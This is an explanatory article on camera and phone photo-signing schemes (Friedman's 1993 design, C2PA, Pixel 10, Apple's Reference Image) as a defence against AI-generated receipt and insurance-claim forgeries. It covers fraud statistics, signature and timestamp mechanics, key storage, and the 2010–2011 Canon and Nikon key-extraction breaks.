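# Hardware-signed photographs as a defence against AI-generated document fraud

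## Forged documents made with AI, and the idea of a camera that signs

A hardware-signed photograph is an image file with a digital signature, a value that the camera or phone computes from the file and a secret number, called the private key, in one of its chips. Anyone can use the matching public key, which is openly available, to check that the file came from that device and has not changed since. Sony and Nikon have built signing into cameras and Google into its Pixel 10 phone, and Apple's version, Reference Image, dates from September 2026. The idea is from 1993, but it has become more pressing because an image generator can now produce a convincing picture of a receipt, dented bumper or passport in under a minute, and many payments depend on such pictures.

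### Fraud by photograph

Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists the usual cases. Banks accept images of cheques, employers repay expenses from pictures of receipts, insurers pay for car and home damage they have seen only in photographs, and people prove their identity with a photo of a passport. Invoices often arrive as attachments too. In each case the organisation decides without seeing the original, and the person who sent the picture usually gains if the organisation accepts it.

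An employee who pays 84 euros for dinner with a client might photograph the paper receipt with a phone and upload the photo to the company's expense system. The accounts department never sees the paper. If 84 euros is under the company's limit for automatic approval, perhaps nobody looks at the photo either.

Faking that receipt used to take some effort. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Faking Receipts with AI*, recalls that it once took special paper and printers, and later, when receipts came out of computers, some artistic skill. Thornton, in *Fake Invoices and Receipts in Accounting*, describes how people faked invoices by cutting and pasting, changing a date or an amount in a genuine document, or billing from a company that does not exist. An image generator needs only a written request. ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (2025), an article from the chartered accountants' institute for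 England and Wales, mentions fakes with the texture of thermal paper, creases, and the slight blur of a phone camera.

Forgers of damage photographs often start with a real photograph. Debevoise shows pictures of a lightly damaged car and a minor water stain, each beside a version in which AI has made the damage look much worse. In both cases some of the damage is real, so the insurer has an awkward choice between paying the genuine part of the claim and refusing all of it.

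### How much of it there is

The most quoted figures come from AppZen, which sells software for catching bad expense claims. AI-made receipts accounted for 0% of the fraudulent documents its system flagged in March 2025, about 14% in September 2025 (ICAEW, citing the Financial Times), and 70.8% by mid-May 2026 (PYMNTS, *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud*, 2026). By then, AI had overtaken the websites that sell receipt templates, according to Gaetano's *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (2026).

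The curve is based on a modest 1,471 receipts, totalling $148,143, from 745 employees at 174 companies. TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts* gives the period as the whole fourteen months. The averages are about two receipts per person, $100 per receipt and $850 per company. The 70.8% is a share of the flagged fakes only, so it would have risen just as steeply if the number of fakes had stayed flat while the cheats changed tools. In Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, AppZen's co-founder Kunal Verma calls fake receipts "an extremely small percentage of all receipts submitted by employees", though he finds the speed of the shift dramatic.

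The starting figure of zero also needs care. AppZen can count only the fakes its software recognises, and its *AI-generated fake receipts* describes the detection as still improving, so part of the rise may be due to better detection. The company also has an obvious interest in reporting a steep rise. Still, an increase from zero to seven in ten is too large to attribute entirely to better detection without evidence, and any fakes the software misses would make the true number higher.

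AI fakes are also for smaller amounts than the older template fakes, roughly $100 compared with $182. Verma thinks people keep the amounts low to stay under automatic approval limits, and cites one employee who submitted 45 fakes averaging just under $50. Verma may be right, but people may also be faking small expenses such as lunches because doing so now costs them nothing.

In a survey for Emburse, another seller of expense software, four in ten US employees said they had used AI to make a fake receipt: 19% for a purchase that never happened, 15% to inflate a real one and 6% to replace a receipt they had lost. AppZen's count is much lower, at about four people per affected company. Either AppZen misses nearly all the fakes or the survey greatly overstates how common they are, and the second seems more likely. The 6% are still interesting because they forged receipts for purchases that really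 took place.

In insurance the sums are larger, but the data are poorer. The British insurer Aviva (2026) detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, or about £12,700 per claim. Aviva calls this a record, but it is also the first total to include Direct Line, which Aviva bought that July. The total covers all types of suspected claims fraud, and Aviva does not give a separate figure for cases involving AI. It reports only that AI-generated images and manipulated documents support a growing number of claims, particularly in motor insurance, where fraudsters use them to invent accident scenes and damage. ABI's *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top 1 billion*, from the British insurers' trade association, puts all fraudulent general insurance claims detected by the industry in 2024 at £1.16 billion.

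The evidence indicates that forgery methods are changing fast and that insurers are worried, but it is not yet enough for a firm estimate of the money lost to AI forgeries.

People disagree about whether a careful person can still spot these forgeries. Chris Juneau of SAP Concur, which also sells expense software, tells customers not to trust their eyes. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics, said in November 2025 that he had "yet to see an AI-generated receipt that would genuinely fool me". But he would not have known about any that did, and the generators have improved since. *PhotoProof*, a 2016 paper by Naveh and Tromer, cites an experiment in which non-professionals told forged images from real ones with only about 58% accuracy, and those forgeries predated modern image generators.

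Debevoise suggests other checks: several photographs from different angles with an object in them for scale, a live video call in which the adjuster tells the claimant where to point the phone, a visit, or the original sent by post. These all take time, and the firm warns insurers not to delay or refuse honest claims in their eagerness to catch fraud. A signing camera offers a different kind of check, based on where the file came from rather than how the picture looks.

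### Friedman's camera and the mathematics behind it

Gary Friedman, who led an engineering group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, was worried about photo-editing software. In *The trustworthy digital camera*, Friedman (1993) proposed that the camera itself should sign each picture as it created the file, before anyone could access it. He filed a patent application the same month, *Digital Camera with Apparatus for Authentication of Images* (1993), which describes the design in detail.

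The camera first computes a hash of the photograph. A hash function, written H, turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice today, always returns 256 bits. Friedman illustrates the idea with a toy version that cuts the file into pieces of 16 kilobits and combines them by exclusive-or, so that each bit of the result records whether the pieces have an odd or even number of 1s in that position. This version would be useless in a real camera, because a forger could flip the bit at the same position in two pieces without changing whether the number of 1s is odd or even, and the hash would stay the same. A proper hash function mixes its input so thoroughly that changing one bit of the receipt photograph gives a completely different H(photo). Two files with the same hash must exist, because there are more possible photographs than 256-bit strings,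 but the scheme needs nobody to be able to find a second file that matches a photograph the camera has already signed.

In a key pair, the public key is easy to compute from the private key, but the reverse should be practically impossible. RSA, one of the signature methods that NIST's *Digital Signatures* lists for US government use, is one example. The owner picks two prime numbers, multiplies them to get n, and publishes n together with a number e. The private key is a number d, chosen so that raising a number to the power d and then to the power e gives back the original number, if you keep only the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone who could split n into its primes could work out d, but this is hard because real values of n run to hundreds of digits.

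With the primes 3 and 11, n is 33, and e = 3 and d = 7 will do. Suppose the hash of the receipt photograph is 4. The camera computes 4 to the power 7, which is 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the employer raises 16 to the power 3, gets 4,096, divides by 33 and finds a remainder of 4. That equals the hash of the photograph, so the signature is good. If someone has edited the photograph and its hash is now 5, the two numbers disagree. (Real systems also pad the hash in a fixed way before signing, and many use elliptic curves in place of RSA.)

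Whatever the method, the two operations have the same form:

s = Sign(private key, H(photo))

Verify(public key, H(photo), s) = true or false

The camera runs the signing algorithm and stores the signature s with the photograph. The verifier, the person or system that checks the photograph, computes a new hash from the received file and runs the verification algorithm. The photograph stays readable because signing does not encrypt it.

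Verify returns true for any matching pair of keys, including a pair that a forger made on a laptop, so the employer has to know that the public key belongs to a real camera. Friedman wanted the manufacturer to keep a list of the public keys of all its cameras and hand out updated copies freely. If a forger opened a camera and swapped in a chip with a home-made key, its signatures would not match any key on the list.

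Current schemes mostly use certificates for this. A certificate is a short statement, "this public key belongs to a phone of this model", with the issuer's own signature on it:

certificate = (public key, description, Sign(issuer's private key, H(public key, description)))

The phone sends its certificate along with the photograph. The employer checks the issuer's signature on the certificate, takes the phone's public key from it, and uses that key to check the photograph's signature. The employer needs to know in advance only the public keys of a few issuers, called certification authorities, not every phone's key. But the employer now has to trust the issuers, and someone has to decide which of them deserve that trust.

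Much of the rest of Friedman's design is still recognisable. One processor computes the hash, and a second, secure one holds the private key in memory that nobody can read once the camera leaves the factory. Each camera has its own pair of keys, so a stolen key discredits only that camera and not the whole product line. Friedman advised makers to destroy their records of the private keys after production and, because no cryptography lasts forever, to use longer keys and better algorithms in each new model. He also warned that makers would need a good deal of insurance against lawsuits if a disgruntled employee stole a key and used it to authenticate false pictures.

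He also wanted the camera to print a coloured border around each picture with the date and time, the light level, the distance at which the lens had focused and, once the receivers were small enough, the satellite position. The border would be part of the signed file. The focusing distance was meant to expose recapture, in which someone photographs an altered picture so that the camera signs it as new. If the clock failed or someone tampered with it, the camera would print a row of Xs instead of the date. Three years later, *An Authenticated Camera* (Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues, 1996) set out protocols to show that a specific camera took an image at a specific time and place. The protocols required the camera to communicate with a base station before and after each series of pictures.

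Friedman named insurance claims as one of the obvious uses, but the fraud he described was quite unlike today's. In his example, the insurer's own staff take the pictures, and a criminal later breaks into the insurer's computers and alters the images. A signature made at the moment of capture protects well against this because the person holding the camera is honest. In the expense claim, the employee owns the phone, chooses what to photograph and receives the money. The employer has reason to doubt the person carrying the private key, so the defence depends far more on the chip that guards the key and on what happens in front of the lens.

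### What the employer learns about the 84 euros

Suppose the employee's phone signs the photograph of the receipt and Verify returns true. According to NIST, a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. Here the signatory is the phone, so the employer knows that this device's key signed exactly these bytes. If there is a certificate, its issuer also vouches that the key belongs to a particular kind of phone.

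If an employee photographs a receipt and then changes 84 to 184 in an editing app, the file's hash changes and the original signature no longer verifies. If the employee instead asks an image generator for a restaurant receipt, the resulting file has no camera signature. Anyone can do either from a desk, and a company that required signed photographs would stop these versions of the fraud.

But the restaurant signed nothing, so Verify can return true for a photograph of a receipt that the restaurant never issued, such as one that the employee generated, printed and photographed. Nor can the employer tell from the signature whether the employee paid the bill or picked up someone else's receipt, whether the guest was a client or a relative, or whether the same receipt was submitted last month in another photograph. Friedman acknowledged this general limit in 1993, when he wrote that people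 would always be able to lie with a photograph by using false perspective or a misleading caption. The employer would need evidence from the restaurant to confirm that it issued the receipt. ICAEW reports that many companies are already trying out digital receipts that merchants send to them directly.

A false result is just as easy to misread. Naveh and Tromer point out that changing a single bit breaks the signature. If the employee crops out the edge of the tablecloth, or a messaging app compresses the photograph on its way to the accounts department, Verify returns false for an honest expense claim, just as it would for a forged total.

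## What the camera signs, and at what moment

A phone makes several versions of every picture on the way to the JPEG that the employee uploads, although the formula Sign(private key, H(photo)) treats the photograph as one fixed file. Each version has its own hash, so a signature on one fails on all the others, and the designer has to choose which to sign. Signing early leaves less opportunity for tampering, but a later signature covers the picture that people will look at.

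### From the sensor to the JPEG

A camera sensor is a grid of light detectors, each behind a coloured filter. Each detector records only a red, a green or a blue value, as Apple's engineers explained to developers in June 2026. A sensor with 12 million detectors gives 12 million numbers, but a colour picture of that size needs 36 million, three for every pixel. The phone estimates the other 24 million, two thirds of the total, from neighbouring values, a step called demosaicing. If a detector measured only red, and the four green detectors around it read 100, 104, 98 and 102, a simple program would give that pixel a green value of 101, their average. Better programs also look for edges, so that the black print on a receipt does not smear into the white paper.

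The phone then removes noise, sharpens edges, adjusts the colours and brightens the corners that the lens left dark. Tone mapping squeezes the range of brightness the sensor recorded into the narrower range a screen can show, so a white receipt and the dim table under it both show detail. Finally, JPEG compression makes the file much smaller by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice.

Phones also combine several exposures. Apple describes the standard iPhone photograph as "a multi-frame fused image", so the sensor may never have recorded exactly that picture at any single moment. AI processing could alter the picture further. 9to5Mac's *Apple study shows how an AI-powered ISP could dramatically improve low-light iPhone* reports that Apple researchers have put a diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators, into the processing of very dark photographs, where it recovers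 detail that would otherwise be lost. In a badly lit restaurant, a model like that might make the total on a receipt readable. It might also get a digit wrong, and a camera that signed the processed photograph would then be signing an incorrect total.

### Signing the finished file

Most signing cameras sign the photo once the JPEG is complete. They follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that defines an open format for signed records of a media file's origin and edits. Leica, Sony and Nikon use the standard in their cameras, and Google uses it in the Pixel 10, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026). The records are publicly known as Content Credentials. A single record is technically called a manifest, and the camera usually stores it inside the image file.

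A manifest contains assertions, which are statements about the file. In the example from C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a camera records some information about itself, a thumbnail of the picture, and hashes that bind the photograph to the manifest. Other assertions can give the time and place of capture, later edits, and any use of AI, according to C2PA's explainer for version 2.4 of the standard.

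One assertion holds the hash of the image file. This hash cannot cover every byte, because the manifest sits inside the file, and writing the hash into the manifest would change the file and so make the hash wrong. The camera therefore leaves the manifest's own bytes out of the calculation, as imgkey's *c2pa manifest structure* explains. It then computes a hash of each assertion, collects these hashes in a list known as the claim, and signs the claim. With just two assertions, and leaving out some smaller fields, the manifest for the receipt would contain:

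A1 = H(image file without the manifest)

A2 = "a camera captured this picture"

claim = (H(A1), H(A2))

s = Sign(private key, H(claim))

It also contains the phone's certificate and, normally, a trusted timestamp, which is a signed statement of the time from a clock the user does not control.

If the employee now changes 84 to 184 in the picture, the hash of the image no longer matches the one in A1. The employee can write the new hash into A1, but then H(A1) no longer matches the one in the claim. Correcting the claim changes H(claim), so the signature s no longer verifies, and making a new signature requires the private key. The same chain protects A2 and any other assertion, such as the time or the camera model.

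A valid C2PA manifest is well formed, has not been tampered with, and was signed by someone on a list of trusted signers. Validation does not check whether the manifest's assertions are true, so if a camera writes "a camera captured this picture" into the manifest of a file that came from somewhere else, the manifest is still valid.

The main weakness of signing at the end is that the signature covers whatever data reaches the last step, so anyone who can alter the data earlier gets the alteration signed. Apple's paper on its own design (2026) describes two ways to do this. An attacker can feed false pixel data into the connection between the sensor and the processor, or take over the phone's operating system and change the picture before the phone signs it.

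An employee with full control of a phone could, for instance, replace the sensor's data with an AI-generated picture of a receipt for 184 euros. The phone would process the picture, compress it, compute the hash and sign it. Verify would return true when the employer ran it, and the file would look just like that of a genuine photograph. The employee could do this without stealing the private key. A fault in the camera's software can have the same effect, as when a Nikon camera signed a composite image.

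The Pixel 10's camera app has the highest security rating that C2PA currently defines. Even so, Google acknowledges in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and that both need the latest security patches. Google says it is working with C2PA on future ratings that would push the protection deeper into the hardware.

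How much this matters depends on the sum at stake. Hardly anyone would learn to break into a well-patched phone for 100 euros. But one skilled person could build and sell a tool that does it, much as websites sell receipt templates, so other cheats would only have to buy it.

Signing at the end has practical advantages too. The manufacturer can process the picture however it likes, and the signature covers the same JPEG that the employer opens. The Pixel Camera app attaches a manifest to every JPEG it saves, so the owner does not have to decide in advance which photographs will need proof, or remember to change a setting after a car accident.

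### Why a signature on the raw data is not enough

If the sensor signs its own values, no other part of the phone can alter them first, but the signature alone doesn't let an employer check the JPEG they receive. The raw values, r, can't be used as a picture until the phone has applied demosaicing, tone mapping and compression, together called P. The employer therefore receives P(r), while the signature covers H(r), the hash of the raw values. The hash of the JPEG is a different number, and it can't be used to determine whether the JPEG came from r.

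The employee could send the raw data along with the JPEG. To confirm that the two match, the employer would have to repeat the phone's processing exactly, down to the compression settings. Alternatively, the employer could ignore the JPEG and develop the raw data independently. An accounts department is unlikely to do either for a dinner receipt. If the phone develops the image and the employer accepts the result unchecked, a compromised operating system has another opportunity to change the total from 84 to 184.

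Apple rejects signing the raw values because they need a lot of processing before anyone can view them, and it rejects signing at the end of processing because that is too late. It also criticises C2PA systems in general for attaching their records only after capture. This fairly describes the products on sale, but according to C2PA's explainer, either software or hardware can do the signing, so the standard does not seem to rule out an earlier signature.

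### Apple's digital negative

Apple's solution is to sign twice. The sensor signs the raw data inside the phone, then Apple's servers turn that data into a picture and sign it. Apple calls the signed raw data a secure digital negative and the finished picture a reference image, after the old practice of going back to the film when someone doubted a print.

Each sensor generates its own key pair when it first starts up on the production line. It never releases the private key, and Apple certifies the public one. This account comes from *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026). Gregory has worked on trustworthy cameras for the human rights group WITNESS for more than a decade and received a briefing from Apple before the launch. The iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards its keys, also gets a key during manufacture. Apple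 then links the two keys in a record for that phone, according to *«Apple Reference Image»* (Rechsteiner, 2026), an account of the paper for the Swiss site macprime.

To photograph the receipt, the employee selects the Reference mode in the camera app. The sensor restarts through a secure boot, in which the hardware checks that the software is genuine before running it. This puts the sensor in a state where its software cannot modify the pixel data. The sensor signs the data, along with the technical details that it produces itself, immediately after capture and before any demosaicing, tone mapping or compression. The data is already signed when the operating system receives it, so a later change to the 84 would invalidate the signature.

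TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) lists the exposure settings, digital zoom and lens data as details that originate outside the sensor. The Secure Enclave signs these separately. Apple argues that they cannot alter the pixel values, whatever they contain. A false zoom value could presumably still affect how much of the scene appears in the finished picture, but that is a much smaller power than being able to change the total on a photographed document.

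The phone stores the negative as a DNG file, a common format for raw photographs, next to an ordinary photograph that the employee can edit as usual. The negative can stay on the phone indefinitely. According to Rechsteiner, the employee can also pass it on undeveloped, so perhaps an accounts department could develop it.

Developing starts when the user taps a badge on the picture. The phone sends the raw image, the signatures, the time limits and the sensor's hardware identifiers to Private Cloud Compute, a group of Apple servers that Apple designed so that nobody, including its own staff, can see the data they process. The servers work in a fixed order:

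1. They check the signatures of the sensor and the Secure Enclave.
2. They check in the factory record that both parts belong to the same iPhone. Otherwise a forger might combine a signed picture from one phone with details from another.
3. A neural network gives the raw data a confidence score, based on whether it has the physical characteristics of data from a real Apple sensor.
4. They demosaic the data, apply the tone mapping and compress the result to a JPEG.
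5. Apple's signing service signs the JPEG, with a signature that Apple intends to remain secure for decades.

The neural network is a backup for the signatures. Someone who extracted a sensor's private key could sign any numbers, and every cryptographic check would succeed. But the numbers would also need to look like that sensor's output, including its noise. Gregory explains that Apple tracks the scores over a series of photographs and can revoke all the images from a sensor whose output drifts too far from what is physically plausible. This check is probabilistic, unlike the signature checks, which either succeed or fail.

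The employee ends up with two pictures. If someone edits the ordinary one to show 184 euros, the reference image still shows 84. After development, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photographs and erases it 30 days later unless the user restores it.

Reference Image works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, and it cannot authenticate a photograph taken in the normal mode. It was also not available everywhere at launch. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) reports that the feature is unavailable throughout China and that iPhone users in the European Union can develop and view these pictures but not take them. An employee there may therefore have to wait to photograph a receipt this way, although the timings later in this section assume that the feature is available.

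### Trusting Apple instead of the phone

Like a C2PA camera, Private Cloud Compute signs at the end of processing, but the processing happens on a computer the employee cannot touch and starts from data the sensor has already signed. The employer does not have to trust the software on the employee's phone, but does have to rely on Apple for several things.

The server must develop the photograph honestly, because a server that can turn raw values into a picture could also change the picture. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's answer that experts can examine the software that develops the picture. Apple also records every production version in a public log that it cannot secretly rewrite, so it would be difficult to publish one program and run another. This is better than a promise alone, but in practice an employer will be relying on the few specialists who examine the software.

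The neural network is harder to inspect. Gregory reports that Apple keeps the network's workings private and finds this defensible, since a forger who knew them could adjust a fake until it scored well. But the secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to find out how many fakes the network would miss or how often it would wrongly flag a genuine photograph. Apple can refuse to authenticate pictures from a sensor it suspects, and the owner of a phone with an unusual but genuine sensor would have little evidence to challenge the refusal.

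Apple makes the final signature on every reference image with the same key, which helps to stop outsiders from linking two pictures to one phone. This also concentrates the risk, which Friedman avoided by giving each camera its own key. A thief who obtained Apple's key could probably make any picture pass as a reference image, and people would then have reason to doubt the genuine ones. Apple can presumably guard one key in a data centre better than millions of owners can guard their phones, but a failure there would be far worse.

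The photographer's promised anonymity depends on the same Apple servers, a dependence that developers have objected to, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). A negative is of little use to an employer until Apple's service develops it, so the owner needs Apple to keep that service running.

The exchange still looks worthwhile as a defence against document fraud. Moving the decisive steps from the employee's phone to Apple's servers takes them out of the control of the employee, who has a motive to cheat. Apple has no interest in whether the employee is reimbursed 84 euros or 184. A journalist with reason to fear large companies or governments might see the exchange differently.

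### When was the photograph taken?

A signature needs a reliable time because certificates expire, and a verifier who finds an expired one needs to know whether the camera signed before or after the expiry date. According to C2PA's specification, a trusted timestamp lets people check a signature indefinitely, because it shows whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing. The signing time can also serve as evidence, for example when an insurer wants to know whether a photograph of a dented bumper was taken before the policy began.

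The simplest source of a photograph's date is the phone's own clock, but the owner can set it to any date, and signing a wrong date does not correct it. Apple criticises earlier systems for relying on the time from the general operating system, which it considers plainly inadequate.

An outside timestamp authority is more reliable. The phone sends it a hash, and the authority adds the current time and signs both:

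timestamp = (time, Sign(authority's private key, H(hash, time)))

The timestamping authority does not need to see the photograph. Verifiers have to know which authorities to trust, and C2PA (2025) keeps a separate trust list for them. C2PA also allows manifests that only add a timestamp, which it describes as "proof of existence" at a given time. The timestamp proves only that the data existed by then. If an employee takes a photograph in January and gets a timestamp in March, the timestamp is correct but does not show that the photograph existed in January. Getting a timestamp also requires a network connection.

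Google wanted the Pixel 10 to timestamp photos without an internet connection. Lynch and Hanna describe a clock in a secure part of the phone's main chip, isolated from the clock that the user can change. The phone sets it from a trusted source whenever it is online, and the clock keeps running offline for as long as the phone stays switched on. The phone can then sign its own exact timestamp when the user presses the shutter, even offline, provided that the secure part of the chip can be trusted. But the timestamp records when the phone signed the image, so if an attacker has slipped an old picture into the processing, the phone will still give it the current date and time.

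Apple does not ask the phone for the time at all. Its timestamp service sends each phone a signed token containing the current time, on average every 15 minutes, and the phone keeps the latest one. When the employee takes a photograph, the sensor signs this token together with the pixels. Nobody could have had the token before the service issued it, so the sensor must have signed the picture later than that. The principle is the same as holding up today's newspaper in a photograph. Afterwards the phone requests a second token for the picture, which proves that the picture already existed by then. If the tokens show the times t1 and t2,

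t1 ≤ time of capture ≤ t2

Suppose the employee photographs the receipt at 21:47 on 12 November 2026. The phone received its last token at 21:38 and receives the next at 21:48, so the employer can be sure the sensor captured the picture within those ten minutes. If tokens came exactly every 15 minutes, the latest one would be seven and a half minutes old on average when a photograph was taken. But Apple gives 15 minutes only as an average. If the gaps vary, the expected age is higher, because a photograph is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one.

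The window is wider in a cellar restaurant with no signal. The latest token might date from 19:24, just before the employee went downstairs, and the phone cannot request the second token until it is back on the street. If the first token fails its check, Apple uses 31 March 2026 as the lower bound for everyone, because the feature did not exist before then.

| Situation | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width of the window |
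|---|---|---|---|
| Signal throughout dinner | 21:38 | 21:48 | 10 minutes |
| No signal from 19:30 to 22:10 | 19:24 | 22:11 | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Flight mode from the morning before until the morning after | 08:50 on 11 November | 09:05 on 13 November | 48 hours 15 minutes |
| First token fails its check | 31 March 2026 | 21:48 on 12 November | about 226 days |

The Pixel does better in the cellar because its own clock would still give 21:47. The strength of Apple's window is that it always contains the true time, as long as the sensor and Apple's service are sound, even if a dishonest owner widens it by staying offline. Someone who takes a photograph in December could produce a window that also covers November, but not one that excludes December. An employer could refuse any window longer than, say, a day, though that rule would be hard on people who work on ships or in remote places.

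A window from 21:38 to 21:48 fits a receipt that the restaurant printed at 21:40. If an employee invents the dinner two weeks later, prints a receipt and photographs it, the window's lower bound will be two weeks after the date on the paper. But many honest employees keep their receipts in a wallet and photograph them all at the end of the month, so a late window gives the accounts department a reason to ask about the receipt but is only weak evidence of fraud.

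## Keeping the private key inside the device

All of these checks depend on the private key staying in the phone. If the employee could copy it to a laptop, the laptop could sign an AI-generated receipt for 184 euros and Verify would return true. The employee has years to try to extract the key undisturbed. Boing Boing's *Dmitry Sklyarov and co. crack Canon's "image verification" anti-photoshopping tool* (2010) says the basic difficulty is that the camera holds a secret its owner must not learn.

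### How a chip uses a key without giving it out

Secure hardware handles this by accepting only a few commands. Two of them matter here:

create() → public key, label

sign(label, H(claim)) → s

The first command makes the chip take a random number from a physical source, such as electrical noise in its own circuits, and create the private key from it. The chip then computes the public key and returns it with a label for later use. For the second command, the camera app sends the label and a hash, and the chip computes the signature internally and returns only that. No command returns the private key, so even a program that controls the whole phone cannot get the key by sending commands to the chip.

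The key is still physically stored in the chip, so an owner with a laboratory can try to extract it. The power a chip draws while signing can depend slightly on the bits of the key, so measuring it can help reveal them. A laser pulse or a dip in the voltage can also cause a calculation error that reveals some of the bits. Chip makers respond with random delays, repeated calculations and sensors that shut the chip down, which make extraction more expensive but not impossible.

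### Four places for a key

The cheapest place to keep the key is in ordinary storage, either as a file or as part of the camera's software, perhaps scrambled. Anyone who can run their own program on the device can probably find it. Servers that sign images can have the same weakness. The security company SentinelOne describes a 2026 flaw that applications inherit from the shared C2PA software kit. SentinelOne knew of no public code for exploiting the flaw, but it advises operators to look for new Content Credentials from unfamiliar machines, which may be a sign that someone is misusing leaked signing material.

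The private key is better protected in an isolated area of the main processor, where a small second operating system runs in memory that the phone's normal software cannot read. This needs no extra chip, but the two systems share a processor, and flaws in the hardware or the small system can expose the key. The Pixel 10's trusted clock runs in this kind of environment.

A separate security chip has its own processor and memory and exchanges only short messages with the rest of the device. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes a prototype by Canon and Reuters that used such a chip, a Trusted Platform Module, to prevent anyone from extracting or cloning the keys. But the chip receives only a hash of the picture, so it cannot distinguish a photograph from a forgery.

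Apple's image sensor signs only its own readings, so the phone's operating system cannot make it sign any other picture. But this requires a custom sensor. People have also been attacking the security chips in bank cards for decades, while outsiders have only been able to examine Apple's sensor since September 2026.

| Place for the key | What it takes to copy the key | What it takes to get a forgery signed without copying it |
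|---|---|---|
| Ordinary storage | Running a program on the device | Running a program on the device |
| Isolated area of the main processor | A flaw in the isolated area, or a physical attack | Control of the camera app or operating system |
| Separate security chip | An expensive physical attack, or a flaw in the chip | Control of the camera app or operating system |
| Image sensor | A physical attack on the sensor, or a flaw in it | A flaw in the sensor, or a false scene in front of the lens |

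### What the Pixel's certificate tests

The Pixel 10 uses a separate chip, the Titan M2, which apps reach through an Android feature called StrongBox. Lynch and Hanna explain that the chip generates and stores the keys for C2PA signatures. Google's certification authority issues a certificate only after checking that the chip generated the key. The chip signs the photograph of the receipt with a key that it uses for nothing else.

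The Titan M2 has passed an evaluation under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which licensed laboratories test security products. It was tested at AVA_VAN.5, the highest of five levels of vulnerability analysis. At this level, the laboratory studies the chip's design, searches methodically for weaknesses and tries to exploit them, assuming an attacker with what the scheme calls high attack potential. It scores each attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment required. The product fails if any successful attack has a score within that attacker's reach.

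Canon's earlier system also had a certificate. According to sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, the EOS-1D Mark III and its verification kit were certified in August 2007 at a level called EAL2. Under the rules of the time, an EAL2 evaluation tested resistance only to attackers with basic potential, so an insurer that is told a camera is "certified" should ask for the level.

Even an AVA_VAN.5 rating only indicates that extracting the key would be very difficult with the methods known at the time of the test. The rating covers only the chip, not the camera app or Android.

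### What one theft exposes

Because no hardware is perfect, designers also have to limit the damage from a successful theft. Suppose a maker sells a million cameras of one model and each takes 5,000 photographs. The damage depends on how many cameras and photographs share a key:

| Key arrangement | What one stolen key can imitate | Genuine photographs it puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| One key for the whole model | Any of the million cameras | 5 billion |
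| One key per device | One camera | 5,000 |
| One key per photograph | One photograph's certificate | 1 |

The genuine photographs come into doubt because a verifier cannot tell the owner's signatures from the thief's. A trusted timestamp from before the theft can rescue some of them, if anyone knows when the theft happened. Schneier (2011), in *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, recalls that his 1996 paper on authenticated cameras proposed a hash chain to limit the harm from a stolen key. In such a chain, each record includes the hash of the one before it:

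h₁ = H(photo 1), h₂ = H(h₁, photo 2), h₃ = H(h₂, photo 3)

A thief who takes the key in June cannot insert a forged picture among the March photographs without changing every later value. That change can be detected only if someone outside the camera has kept one of the original later values for comparison.

The Pixel uses a separate key for each photograph, an arrangement Google chose mainly for privacy. A thief could still sign a thousand forgeries with one stolen key, but they would all carry the same certificate, and anyone who saw two different pictures with that certificate would have clear evidence of fraud. The table's last row also assumes that the thief gets only one key. Someone who broke the chip itself might take every unused key in it and keep requesting certificates for new ones.

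A stolen key does more damage if verifiers keep accepting its signatures. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that software conforming to version 2.2 of the C2PA standard accepted manifests signed with certificates already known to be compromised. They suggested improvements, some of which Google and C2PA have since adopted.

### Canon in 2010 and Nikon in 2011

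Two camera makers that relied on shared keys had their verification systems broken. Canon sold a system that added verification data to each photograph, and the Associated Press used it. On 30 November 2010 ElcomSoft, a Moscow company that makes forensic and password-recovery software, announced in *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010) that it had extracted signing keys from Canon cameras. It published altered pictures that passed Canon's verification kit. Computerworld reported that one showed an astronaut planting the Soviet flag on the moon.

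ElcomSoft's analyst Dmitry Sklyarov had obtained keys for ten models. His slides, *Forging Canon Original Decision Data* (2011), explain why a single extraction had such a wide effect. Canon used a keyed hash, in which the same secret both makes and checks the value, rather than a key pair. In the second version of the system, all cameras of a model shared that secret. Canon also mixed in each camera's body number, but this number was not secret because the camera wrote it into the photograph's data.

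The third version of Canon's verification system, introduced in 2007, gave each camera its own secret key. But Sklyarov found that the key from one camera could produce valid data that appeared to come from any other. The verification kit apparently did not tie each key to one body number. Separate keys limit the damage from a stolen key only if the verifier can tell which camera each key belongs to, and a certificate can provide that link.

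Five months later ElcomSoft did the same to Nikon. Katalov (2011), in *Nikon Image Authentication System*, reports that Nikon used a proper key pair, but that the cameras handled the private key so badly that ElcomSoft could extract it. Nikon's software accepted the forged pictures. Katalov, ElcomSoft's chief executive, lists nine affected models, from the D200 to the D3X, and writes that the loss invalidated all their signatures, which suggests that they shared one key. Nikon had recommended the system to insurers, among others. Imaging Resource had not tested the claim, but its article *Exploit found in Nikon Image Authentication, claims ElcomSoft* (2011) pointed out that if it was true, customers could no longer rely on past images either.

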